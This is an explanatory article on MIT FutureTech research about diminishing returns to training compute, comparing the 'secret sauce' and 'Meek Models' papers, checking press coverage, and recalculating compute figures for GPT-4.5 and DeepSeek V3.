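# MIT FutureTech on diminishing returns to AI scale

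## What the MIT studies found and what was reported

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed by Neil Thompson, studies the technology and economics of progress in computing. In 2025 and 2026 its members published three papers on what developers of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) gain by training them with ever more computing power. The papers address different questions, and it is easy to cite one paper's conclusion under another's title and date.

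In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February 2026, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found that training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into making a model, explains 80–90% of performance among the highest-performing models of the day. They did not conclude that scaling up no longer brings worthwhile gains. The claim that the "bigger is better" approach "may be reaching the point of diminishing returns" comes from Murray's article *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, published by MIT's business school. Murray was writing about an older paper by a mostly different team. That paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), argued that models built on small budgets will in time come close to the best ones.

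Murray's article also includes advice from Jayson Lynch that companies that fine-tune models for particular uses (train them further on a smaller, chosen set of data), or apply their own high-quality data, will be better placed than companies that build ever-bigger systems. This is a remark about business strategy, not an experimental result. For their paper, Lynch, Gundlach and Thompson built a mathematical model, fitted curves and compared commercial models on a public leaderboard, but did not fine-tune any models. In the February paper, Mertens and colleagues give fine-tuning and good data as examples of what a company's "secret sauce" might contain. They also list fine-tuning as a possible reason why individual models do better or worse than their compute, date and developer would suggest. But they did not measure the effect of either one, and their method cannot separate the effect of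 fine-tuning from other differences between companies and models.

### The papers in order

Gundlach and colleagues posted *Meek Models* on 10 July 2025, as the longer version of a paper for a workshop on AI governance at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They compared a hypothetical developer who spends $1,000 on a training run every year with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. The poorer developer still improves, because chips and methods get better for everyone. In their model, the gap between the two developers grows to a peak and then closes. Murray's article followed in the same year, since it describes the success of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as coming "earlier this year".

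Another MIT group, the Initiative on the Digital Economy, repeated the argument in *AI* (2026), its first research brief of that year. The brief describes *Meek Models* as a recent working paper, so anyone who first read about the idea there could reasonably take it for a 2026 finding. The brief also misprints the number of operations that Gundlach and colleagues assumed a dollar buys, giving 1,017 instead of about 10^17. At the misprinted rate, the $1,000 run would come to about a million operations, which a phone can do in far less than a second.

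Mertens and colleagues posted the "secret sauce" paper on 6 February 2026. They collected test scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated how much of the difference in performance came from compute, methods shared across the field, lasting advantages of particular companies, and factors specific to each model. Compute mattered most among the top models. Among lower-scoring models, technique mattered a great deal, and some developers needed far less compute than others to reach the same score.

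*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up to *Meek Models* by the same researchers and two colleagues, presented in July 2026 at the second edition of the same workshop. It showed that the outcome depends on how one measures ability. Low-budget models catch up on any measure that has a ceiling, but on some measures without one the frontier keeps its lead permanently. This substantially qualifies the 2025 abstract, which forecast without any such condition that even the fastest-growing companies "will eventually have little advantage in capabilities", although the body of that paper allowed that competitive games might be an exception.

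### Compute, loss and scaling laws

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Developers rarely publish the total, so researchers estimate it from two quantities that are easier to find:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training procedure corrects it. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

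A language model is trained to predict the next token, and its loss measures how badly it does so. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over a long text. It can never reach zero on human writing, because no person or machine could know every next word in advance.

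In 2017 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that more data and computing power improved such systems by mathematically predictable amounts, as TIME recounts, and in 2020 OpenAI gave these regularities the name "scaling laws". The OpenAI paper, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, described the relation between compute and error as a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a given factor always divides the error by a given, smaller factor. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the picture in 2022. They wrote loss as a sum of three terms: a floor that no model can get under, a part that shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and a part that shrinks as it gets more data. For a developer who divides its compute well between the two, Gundlach and colleagues use this version of the law:

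L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss has a floor of 1.7, and a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above it. At the assumed price of compute, the scaling law gives the following results.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 10^17 FLOP per dollar | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $1,000 | 2.550 | – |
| 10^21 | $10,000 | 2.295 | 0.255 |
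| 10^22 | $100,000 | 2.116 | 0.179 |
| 10^23 | $1 million | 1.991 | 0.125 |
| 10^24 | $10 million | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10^25 | $100 million | 1.843 | 0.061 |

The step from $1,000 to $10,000 lowers the loss four times as much as the step from $10 million to $100 million.

Buyers care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The February study relies mainly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. As compute grows, scores on such a test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off below 100%. To straighten the curve, Mertens and colleagues convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They estimate that a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score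 of 30% to about 49%, but a score of 80% only to about 90%.

### Three things "diminishing returns" can mean

People use "diminishing returns" for at least three different claims, and much of the confusion about the MIT papers comes from conflating them.

The mildest claim is that each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. Every power law implies this. Thompson wrote about it long before the current argument, in a 2021 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, worked through an example with models that write computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would have raised it to only about 80%, and a trillion to 90%. The record at the time already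 exceeded those figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. Shrinking gains are not evidence that scaling is failing, because the power law predicts them. Murray's phrase about "reaching the point" of diminishing returns is therefore a little inaccurate, since returns diminish from the start.

A more serious claim is that results have fallen short of the forecast, so that a developer who spends ten times as much gets less improvement than the scaling law predicted. Reports from late 2024 come close to making this claim. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, relayed accounts from inside OpenAI that a model code-named Orion did not reliably beat its predecessor, GPT-4. But the insiders gave no forecast to compare Orion's results with. Orion may have performed exactly as the scaling law predicted and still disappointed people who had hoped for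 another leap.

Neither *Meek Models* nor the July 2026 paper tests for a shortfall, because both take the scaling relation as given. Mertens and colleagues came closer in the February paper, where they checked whether the benefit of additional compute had changed over their study period and found no statistically significant difference. Their data on Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, point the other way. It is the top scorer in the data, but it used its compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. This is limited evidence, because it comes from a single model whose compute outsiders had to estimate.

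The remaining claim is that a big spender's lead over its rivals shrinks, whatever happens to its own progress. This is the subject of *Meek Models*, and the table above shows why shrinking gains might lead to it. A developer with 10^22 FLOP has a hundred times the compute of one with 10^20, and its loss is 0.434 lower. If both increase their compute a thousandfold, the ratio is still a hundred to one, but the difference in loss falls to 0.148, about a third of what it was. Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that the difference eventually closes even if the ratio keeps growing exponentially. Fogelson and colleagues ask on which measures the same thing happens.

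The February finding and the 2025 argument can both be true, because compute can account for nearly all of a lead that is shrinking. The two teams disagree about the consequences. Mertens and colleagues expect developers without superior access to compute to fall behind at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues think it possible that in the long run nobody will keep a large advantage just by having more capital. Part of the difference comes from the period covered, since the February paper measures what happened up to March 2025 and *Meek Models* projects a curve into the future. The rest comes from the choice of measure, which Gundlach and colleagues had not yet worked out in the 2025 paper.

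### How the press told it

Will Knight covered *Meek Models* for Wired in October 2025. In the passage MIT News quotes, he wrote that the largest models "may soon offer diminishing returns compared to smaller models", while efficiency gains could make models on modest hardware more capable over the next decade. This is a fair account of the argument about a shrinking lead, and it keeps the hedges. Murray also describes the model fairly, but presents DeepSeek's R1 as an early sign of what the researchers predict, saying that it cost about $6 million to train and matched much larger systems. That is 6,000 times what the low-budget developer has to spend in the paper's main example.

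A more important omission is that neither Murray nor the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy mentions the mixed results Gundlach and colleagues got when they looked for their predicted convergence in real data. Among models offered at a similar price per token, the gap to the best had narrowed remarkably. When they used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, which is closer to what their main model describes, the gap looked "constant or diverging", and they called the data inconclusive. Readers of either account would think the evidence for convergence was clearer than Gundlach and colleagues did.

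The March 2026 coverage was about the other paper and had nearly the opposite message. Robotics and Automation News reported on 10 March that progress came mainly from massive computing power and much less from proprietary techniques. Its article gives the 80–90% figure correctly and also mentions, further down, the large differences in efficiency among smaller models. A week later, MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) introduced an interview with Thompson about the study and stressed that what drives progress depends on whether a model is at the frontier.

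ZDNET covered the February paper under the headline "AI isn't getting smarter, it's getting more power hungry – and expensive", according to the aggregator Briefly. The headline gets the result wrong. The models did improve, with the top MMLU-Pro score in the study's data rising from 30.2% to 84.6%, and Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for most of the improvement. The article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *AI isn’t getting smarter, it’s getting more power hungry*, has further problems. It describes scaling laws as the rule that accuracy improves "in proportion to computing power", but if that were so, there would be no diminishing returns. It also uses GPT-5.2 as its example of a model that gets better with compute, but the study's data stop in March 2025, months before that model existed, and leave out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before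 they answer.

The idea that scaling is running out has persisted after both rounds of coverage. On 10 November 2026, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report*, an article in The Next Web, that Stanford's long-running study of AI now finds scaling to be "hitting limits". That phrase could mean that gains have fallen short of the forecast, but it could equally mean that they are shrinking as Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law predicts.

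## The case that scale drives the frontier

Whether scaling has hit a limit depends partly on how much it was contributing before. Two earlier papers estimated that contribution. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Neil Thompson also co-wrote, compared more than 200 test results from models of 2012 to 2023 and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and the rest to better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a more even balance for programs that recognise images, with algorithms contributing between 25% and 70% in most comparisons. Mertens and colleagues also examined how much depends on the company that made the model.

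### The models and where the numbers come from

Mertens and colleagues took most of their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, ran the leaderboard until March 2025 and tested thousands of models under the same conditions. All of them are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published their parameters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are not, so the researchers added scores for 87 models from TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro. Some of those scores came from the models' developers.

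Compute was harder to establish because the leaderboard lists parameters but not training tokens. The researchers looked up token counts by hand in release papers and on developers' pages, and found them for 211 base models, which were the basis for 770 leaderboard entries. Anyone can download a base model, train it a little further and submit the result as a new entry. The researchers gave each such entry the token count of its base model. Much of the data therefore consists of families of models with similar compute but often quite different scores.

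Sixteen models, including the top scorer, GPT-4.5, have no published size. The researchers used estimates for these from LifeArchitect.ai, the website of independent analyst Alan D. Thompson (not MIT's Neil Thompson). They left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering.

According to *AI Cartography* (2026), the leaderboard corrects for guessing by rescaling each result so that random guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as 100%. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a guesser gets about 10% right. GPT-4.5's 84.6% corresponds to about 86% correct answers, and Llama 2 70B's 30.2% to about 37%.

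### The regression

A regression fits a formula to data by choosing the coefficients that leave the smallest errors. Mertens and colleagues fitted this one:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log10(C) + period + developer + model-specific effect

C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2. The period term measures shared algorithmic progress. It has separate values for models released up to September 2023, from then to June 2024, and from then to March 2025, with the earliest period set to zero. The developer term has a separate value for each of ten major companies and three groups of other developers, with small developers set to zero. The model-specific effect is the part of a model's performance that the other terms don't explain.

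Log-odds are hard to picture, so the researchers convert each effect into a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would have had the same result. The period effect for the latest models is 0.692. To find the factor M that is worth as much, set

0.789 × log10(C) + 0.692 = 0.789 × log10(M × C)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log10(C) cancels and leaves 0.692 = 0.789 × log10(M). In general:

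M = 10^(effect ÷ compute coefficient)

Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model of late 2024 or early 2025. The effect for the middle period is 0.702, which converts to about 7.8 times as much compute, so on this estimate all of the shared progress came before the middle of 2024.

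By the same formula, DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a factor of 2.3, OpenAI's 0.805 gives about 10, and Microsoft's 1.407 gives about 60. A model from a typical small developer would therefore need about 60 times as much compute to match one from Microsoft, which is known for small models trained on carefully chosen text. Nvidia is about level with Microsoft.

These factors vary greatly in reliability. Microsoft's and Nvidia's effects have small standard errors, but OpenAI's has a standard error of 0.692, nearly as large as the effect itself. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from a fifth to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise. The regression is therefore least informative about the companies whose special techniques matter most for a claim about the frontier, and the data are compatible with either a small or a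 very large developer effect among them.

Another difficulty is that the formula gives each developer a single effect for the whole period. If OpenAI's methods improved between 2023 and 2025 while its compute was also growing, the formula will attribute part of the improvement to compute. Mertens and colleagues note that the model-specific effects pick up changes in a developer's efficiency, but this is true only of changes that did not move together with compute.

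### Why 32% for all models and 88% at the top

To divide the credit across the whole data set, the researchers used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation in scores, developer alone 30%, and the two together 50%. The two overlap because some developers use more compute than others. Compute adds 40 points if it enters the formula first and 20 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 30. Developer adds 30 or 10, so its share is 20, and the two shares add up to 50. With more factors, the method averages over every possible order.

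Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% by this method. Developer and period together account for about 21%, mostly developer, and the other 47% is model-specific. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Yet Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's score to scale, and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

These percentages measure different things. The 32% concerns differences between models' scores. Many models on the leaderboard share the same base and the same compute, so compute cannot explain why their scores differ, and much of the variation must come from elsewhere. The 77% and 88% describe the make-up of one model's score. GPT-4.5 had vastly more compute than almost any other model in the data, so the compute term in its formula is large, regardless of how the hundreds of small models below it score.

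The comparison between the two top models shows how the sum works. The published coefficients are enough to rebuild it.

| Log-odds (rounded) | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and compute | −2.2 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Model-specific | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Score | −0.8 (30.2%) | +1.7 (84.6%) | +2.5 |

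By the researchers' figures, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. Each tenfold increase adds 0.789 to the log-odds of the score, so this rise of 3.7 tenfold steps adds 2.9. If only compute had changed, the score would have gone from 30% to about 89%, so scale accounts for more than the whole improvement.

Compute can account for more than the whole gain only because the model-specific term is negative. The regression predicts a score of about 15% for a typical Meta model of that date with Llama 2 70B's compute, and Llama 2 70B scored twice that. It is in the comparison because it was the best model of its period, and such a model is likely to have done better than its compute would suggest. GPT-4.5 fell a little short of its predicted score of about 90%. Comparing typical models instead removes the model-specific term. The expected gain is then 3.9 log-odds,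 and compute still supplies three quarters of it. That seems a fairer summary of the regression than "more than everything".

### What the authors conclude

The strongest argument for the importance of compute is how far behind the frontier a company would be without more of it. For a model trained in early 2025 with only the compute of Llama 2 70B, the formula predicts a score of about 32%, given the field's shared progress and OpenAI's estimated efficiency. With Microsoft's efficiency instead, it predicts about 46%. Both are far below GPT-4.5's score. The gains from shared methods (a factor of 7.5) and from a company's own methods (a factor of 60) are large, but together they multiply to 450, while compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000.

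Mertens and colleagues infer from this that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute than its rivals. Clever techniques would not make up for a lack of compute at the frontier, even if they do for less advanced models. They also doubt that compute can keep growing as it has. If that growth slows, progress at the frontier may slow "significantly", because it will have to rely on better methods, which have contributed much less so far.

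*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that the slowdown could be worse than this. The team trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and small LSTMs, which came before them. The transformers' efficiency advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. A single compute factor cannot describe an improvement that grows with scale, and a developer whose compute stopped growing would also stop gaining this extra efficiency. But the objection has limited force against the February study, because all the important models of 2022 to 2025 were already transformers. The changes to transformers that Gundlach's team tested helped about equally at every size they tried, though the models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters.

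### A percentage without a natural zero

Unlike the +2.9, the figures of 77% and 88% have the weakness of depending on an arbitrary baseline. To say what percentage of a score comes from compute, one has to choose how much compute counts as none. A logarithmic scale offers no natural choice, because zero FLOP has no logarithm and one FLOP is an arbitrary starting point.

Mertens and colleagues do not state their reference point, but both of their percentages are consistent with one near 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. The shares below use the same coefficients with other reference points.

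| Compute counted as zero | Share of compute, Llama 2 70B | Share of compute, GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10^18 FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 69% | 85% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 52% | 81% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 34% | 78% |

The share for Llama 2 70B can take almost any value, depending on the choice of zero point. GPT-4.5's share is high for every choice in the table and always exceeds Llama 2 70B's, though the size of the gap varies. Given the coefficients and the compute estimates, this supports the claim that frontier performance was "becoming *even more* compute driven", but not a particular size for the increase. The headline figure of 80–90% depends partly on the zero point the researchers chose. The abstract also calls it a share of performance "differences", so readers may confuse it with the 32%. The change of 2.9 log-odds is a better number to debate because it is a difference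 between two models and doesn't depend on the zero point.

### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

That number depends on the study's figure of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 4 × 10^27, which is doubtful. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in its list of the largest models. Epoch labels its estimate "low-precision", but the study's figure is about 60 times larger.

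Epoch AI's estimate of the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 suggests that Mertens and colleagues assume too much computation. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. The largest cluster, running at full speed for the longest time, would have performed 1.4 × 10^27 operations, about a third of what Mertens and colleagues assume. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic would double that maximum, but it would still be below their figure. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the total would be between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations.

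| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | FLOP | Multiple of Llama 2 70B | Log-odds from scale (total change 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10^27 | 4,700 | 2.9 |
| Hardware, high | 5.7 × 10^26 | 680 | 2.2 |
| Hardware, low | 1.2 × 10^26 | 150 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's list | 6.4 × 10^25 | 76 | 1.5 |

The last column keeps the coefficient at 0.789. This slightly understates compute's share of the gain, because lower compute figures for the top models would make the fitted line steeper. With the coefficient fixed, compute explains between three fifths and nine tenths of the gain, down from more than all of it, and remains the largest single factor in every estimate.

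Alan Thompson's size estimates also make the argument partly circular for the sixteen models in question. Thompson (2026) explains that he weighs several kinds of evidence, including prices, chip supplies, private information from the companies, and jumps in scores on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. He infers a model's size in part from its high scores, and the regression then attributes those scores to its size.

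Thompson's stated margin of error is about a factor of two in parameters. Because he bases his token estimates on the parameter figure, a factor-of-two error in parameters could become a factor of four in compute. The margin itself may be too small. In November 2025, the head of xAI said Grok-3 had 3 trillion parameters. Thompson counts this as a match with his own estimate, but the public list on his *Models Table* page puts Grok-3 at 928 billion.

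Mertens and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these compute figures are estimates, which they consider "a worthwhile trade-off" for including the leading models. The trade-off is reasonable, since a study of the frontier needs the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But those models also have the least trustworthy data in the study.

The study's comparison also starts well below the real frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Llama 2, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 25 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The data evidently lack a score for the original GPT-4, since Llama 2 70B is the top scorer for that period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, compute grew about threefold on Epoch AI's list, or between 6 and 27 times on the hardware estimate. Both figures are far below the study's 5,000-fold increase, much of which is the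 gap in compute between Meta and OpenAI.

### The rerun without estimated models

To avoid guesswork, the researchers repeated the analysis without the sixteen estimated models. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2% and training compute that the study puts at 10^25.8 FLOP. The reported contributions to the change from Llama 2 70B are +1.5 log-odds for scale, +0.7 for shared progress, −0.3 for the developer and −0.7 for model-specific effects.

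The table's total of +2.5 cannot be right, because the four components add up to 1.2 and a rise from 30.2% to 73.2% corresponds to about 1.8. The 2.5 is the total for GPT-4.5 and looks like a leftover from the earlier table. The model-specific figure is probably wrong too. The coefficients of the main regression give −0.1 instead, and the components then add up to the required 1.8. If so, scale accounts for about four fifths of the gain, and the rerun supports the original conclusion despite the misprints.

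The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 is a more serious problem. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a part of the network. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 in the compute formula stands for operations per parameter that a token actually uses, so N should be the active count:

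6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP comes from counting all 671 billion parameters, which makes it 18 times too high. DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million chip hours rule it out. Even at the chips' theoretical peak in 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, they would yield only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the study's figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently calculates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

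With the lower figure, DeepSeek V3 had only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase, that accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds gain, or roughly a quarter. The rest would have to come from better methods, including the mixture-of-experts design. Correcting the count for every such model would also change the coefficient, so this share is approximate. But for compute to explain the whole gain, the fitted line would have to be about four times as steep.

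This is the most damaging result for the study's main claim, because it concerns the only comparison at the top for which developers have published both models' sizes. It may also help explain why DeepSeek, a company known for its efficiency, appears as the least efficient of the ten major developers. The mistake could also affect the estimated models. The main parameter column in the *Models Table* page counts all weights, including inactive ones, so the study would overestimate the compute of any proprietary mixture-of-experts model listed there.

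### Other tests, other tests' subjects

The results held up under several of the researchers' other checks. They barely changed when the researchers tried differently shaped curves for the relation between compute and score, which matters because GPT-4.5 is near the ceiling of the test. It also made little difference whether the researchers measured time in quarters, as a smooth trend or in three periods, or whether they added companies such as IBM and Mistral to the list of major developers.

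They also repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a high-school mathematics test. Compute again dominated at the frontier, although its share fell from 75% to 73% instead of rising. Shared progress was worth 11 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times in the first analysis, and the developer mattered somewhat more. The researchers suspect that some companies had focused on mathematics.

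Outside evidence also supports this. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same leaderboard to estimate how well a model with a given amount of compute can perform. They drew a curve that 98% of the models from one period fell below, then checked whether the next period's models stayed below it. On MMLU-Pro they did, to within two percentage points. The curve also held for most of the roughly 2,400 additional open-weight models, released up to March 2026, that the team tested itself. In mathematics, however, newer models kept rising above the earlier curve.

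This fits the finding that shared progress on MMLU-Pro stopped after mid-2024, and is good evidence that compute sets a fairly firm limit on such a test. It also suggests that the choice of test favoured compute. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the best that further training could achieve on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it in mathematics. A study that relies mainly on a knowledge test will therefore find less room for technique than one that tests reasoning.

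Leaving out reasoning models also favors the main result, because it makes progress at the frontier look more dependent on scale. The exclusion was reasonable, since without figures for the compute these models use while answering, they would have looked far more efficient than they are. Mertens and colleagues disclose in a footnote that putting the ten models back doesn't change the decomposition across all models, but makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. By March 2025 the best models were reasoning models, so the frontier the study describes was already becoming outdated.

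### Leadership since the study's data end

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a test of the claim that leaders need more compute than others. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to reason and follow instructions. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute previously needed.

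GPT-5 was not the only exception. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over that period, but they did not always produce the best models. Meta's enormous Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly beat its competitors. These results would be hard to explain if leadership depended only on having the largest training run.

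A company may still need a great deal of compute to lead. Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the budget, and forecast that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. The formula 6 × N × D also leaves out most of what a leading company spends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. Even on Epoch AI's highest assumptions about chips, time and prices, the final run for GPT-4.5 cost about $1.2 billion. Much of the rest went into experiments, which companies use to find better techniques. A developer with few chips can run fewer experiments, so it will tend to fall behind in technique as well as in size.

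## The case that low-budget models catch up

Gundlach and colleagues agree that compute drives performance, but they argue that each additional unit improves it less. A developer who never raises its budget therefore ends up with models that perform close to those of a developer who raises its budget every year. They call the low-budget developer's models "meek", after the biblical promise that the meek shall inherit the earth.

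### Two developers on one curve

MIT FutureTech's researchers imagine two developers who each start with $1,000 for a training run. One spends $1,000 every year, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. That rate is based on past growth. Between 2010 and 2022, the compute used to train large models grew about fivefold a year. The computation chips provided per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so spending accounts for the remaining factor of 3.57 (5 ÷ 1.4).

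Both developers get the better chips and better training methods. The methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year, according to the 2024 study of algorithmic progress that Neil Thompson co-wrote. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it, captures both gains. The $1,000 developer's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year with no increase in spending. The big spender's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold.

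Both amounts then go into the scaling law L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7. The floor of 1.7 is the same for both developers, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other:

gap(t) = A × C₀^(−α) × (e^(−αat) − e^(−αbt))

Here t is the number of years since the two had equal budgets, and C₀ is 10^20 FLOP, the compute that $1,000 bought at the start. The constant A is 1070. The scaling exponent α, which sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows, is 0.155. The logarithms of the yearly growth factors are a = ln 3.92 = 1.366 for the low-budget developer and b = ln 14 = 2.639 for the big spender.

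The factor in front of the bracket is 0.85, which is how far both models start above the floor. The first exponential is the fraction of that distance remaining for the low-budget model after t years, and the second is the same fraction for the high-budget model. Both fractions start at 1, so there is no gap at first. The high-budget model's fraction then shrinks faster, which opens a gap. But that fraction soon gets close to zero while the low-budget model is still improving, so the gap narrows.

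| Year | Big spender's budget | Its loss | Loss of the $1,000 model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 2.265 | 2.388 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 1.917 | 2.119 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.810 | 1.995 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.714 | 1.802 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.702 | 1.735 | 0.034 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.700 | 1.712 | 0.012 |

The last budget is about what the whole world produces in a year, so nobody will follow this path to the end. This has little effect on the result, because in year ten the $1,000 model is only 0.102 above the floor, and no rival can lead it by more than that at any budget. Gundlach and colleagues also tried stopping the growth in investment after five years and found that the gap hardly changed. By the formula, a developer that froze its budget at $580,000 in year five would still lead by 0.064 in year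 ten, compared with 0.088 for one that kept increasing its budget to $340 million.

### When the gap peaks

The gap stops growing when the two models are improving at the same speed. Setting its derivative to zero gives

αa × e^(−αat) = αb × e^(−αbt)

Dividing one side by the other gives b/a = e^(α(b−a)t), and taking logarithms gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(b/a) ÷ (α(b − a))

With the paper's parameters, b/a is 1.93 and its logarithm is 0.659. Dividing that by 0.155 × 1.273 = 0.197 gives 3.3 years as the time when the gap peaks. After that, the low-budget model gains more each year than the high-budget one.

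Murray reports a peak after "roughly five years", which these parameters cannot produce. Slower growth in spending would move the peak later, but never beyond 1 ÷ (αa), or 4.7 years. A peak at five years requires changing another parameter, such as reducing the growth in shared efficiency from 3.92-fold to 2.1-fold a year.

The next table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions. Its third column gives the size of the peak as a share of the starting distance from the floor.

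| Assumption | Peak (years) | Size of peak | Gap back to half its peak (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parameters | 3.3 | 24% | 9.2 |
| α = 0.057, from the 2020 scaling law | 9.1 | 24% | 25 |
| Spending doubles each year | 3.8 | 15% | 10.4 |
| Spending grows tenfold each year | 2.8 | 35% | 8.0 |
| Only chips improve, not methods | 7.9 | 52% | 26 |
| Growth rates in the July 2026 paper | 3.5 | 22% | 9.7 |

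The last row uses the newer estimates of Fogelson and colleagues, who put yearly growth at 1.36 for chips, 2.8 for methods and 3.0 for spending. Gundlach and colleagues write that their conclusions do not depend much on such choices. This holds for the direction, since the gap closes in every row, but not for the timing. With the older exponent, or without better methods, the gap takes about 25 years to fall to half its peak. Spending growth matters least, although it gets most of the attention.

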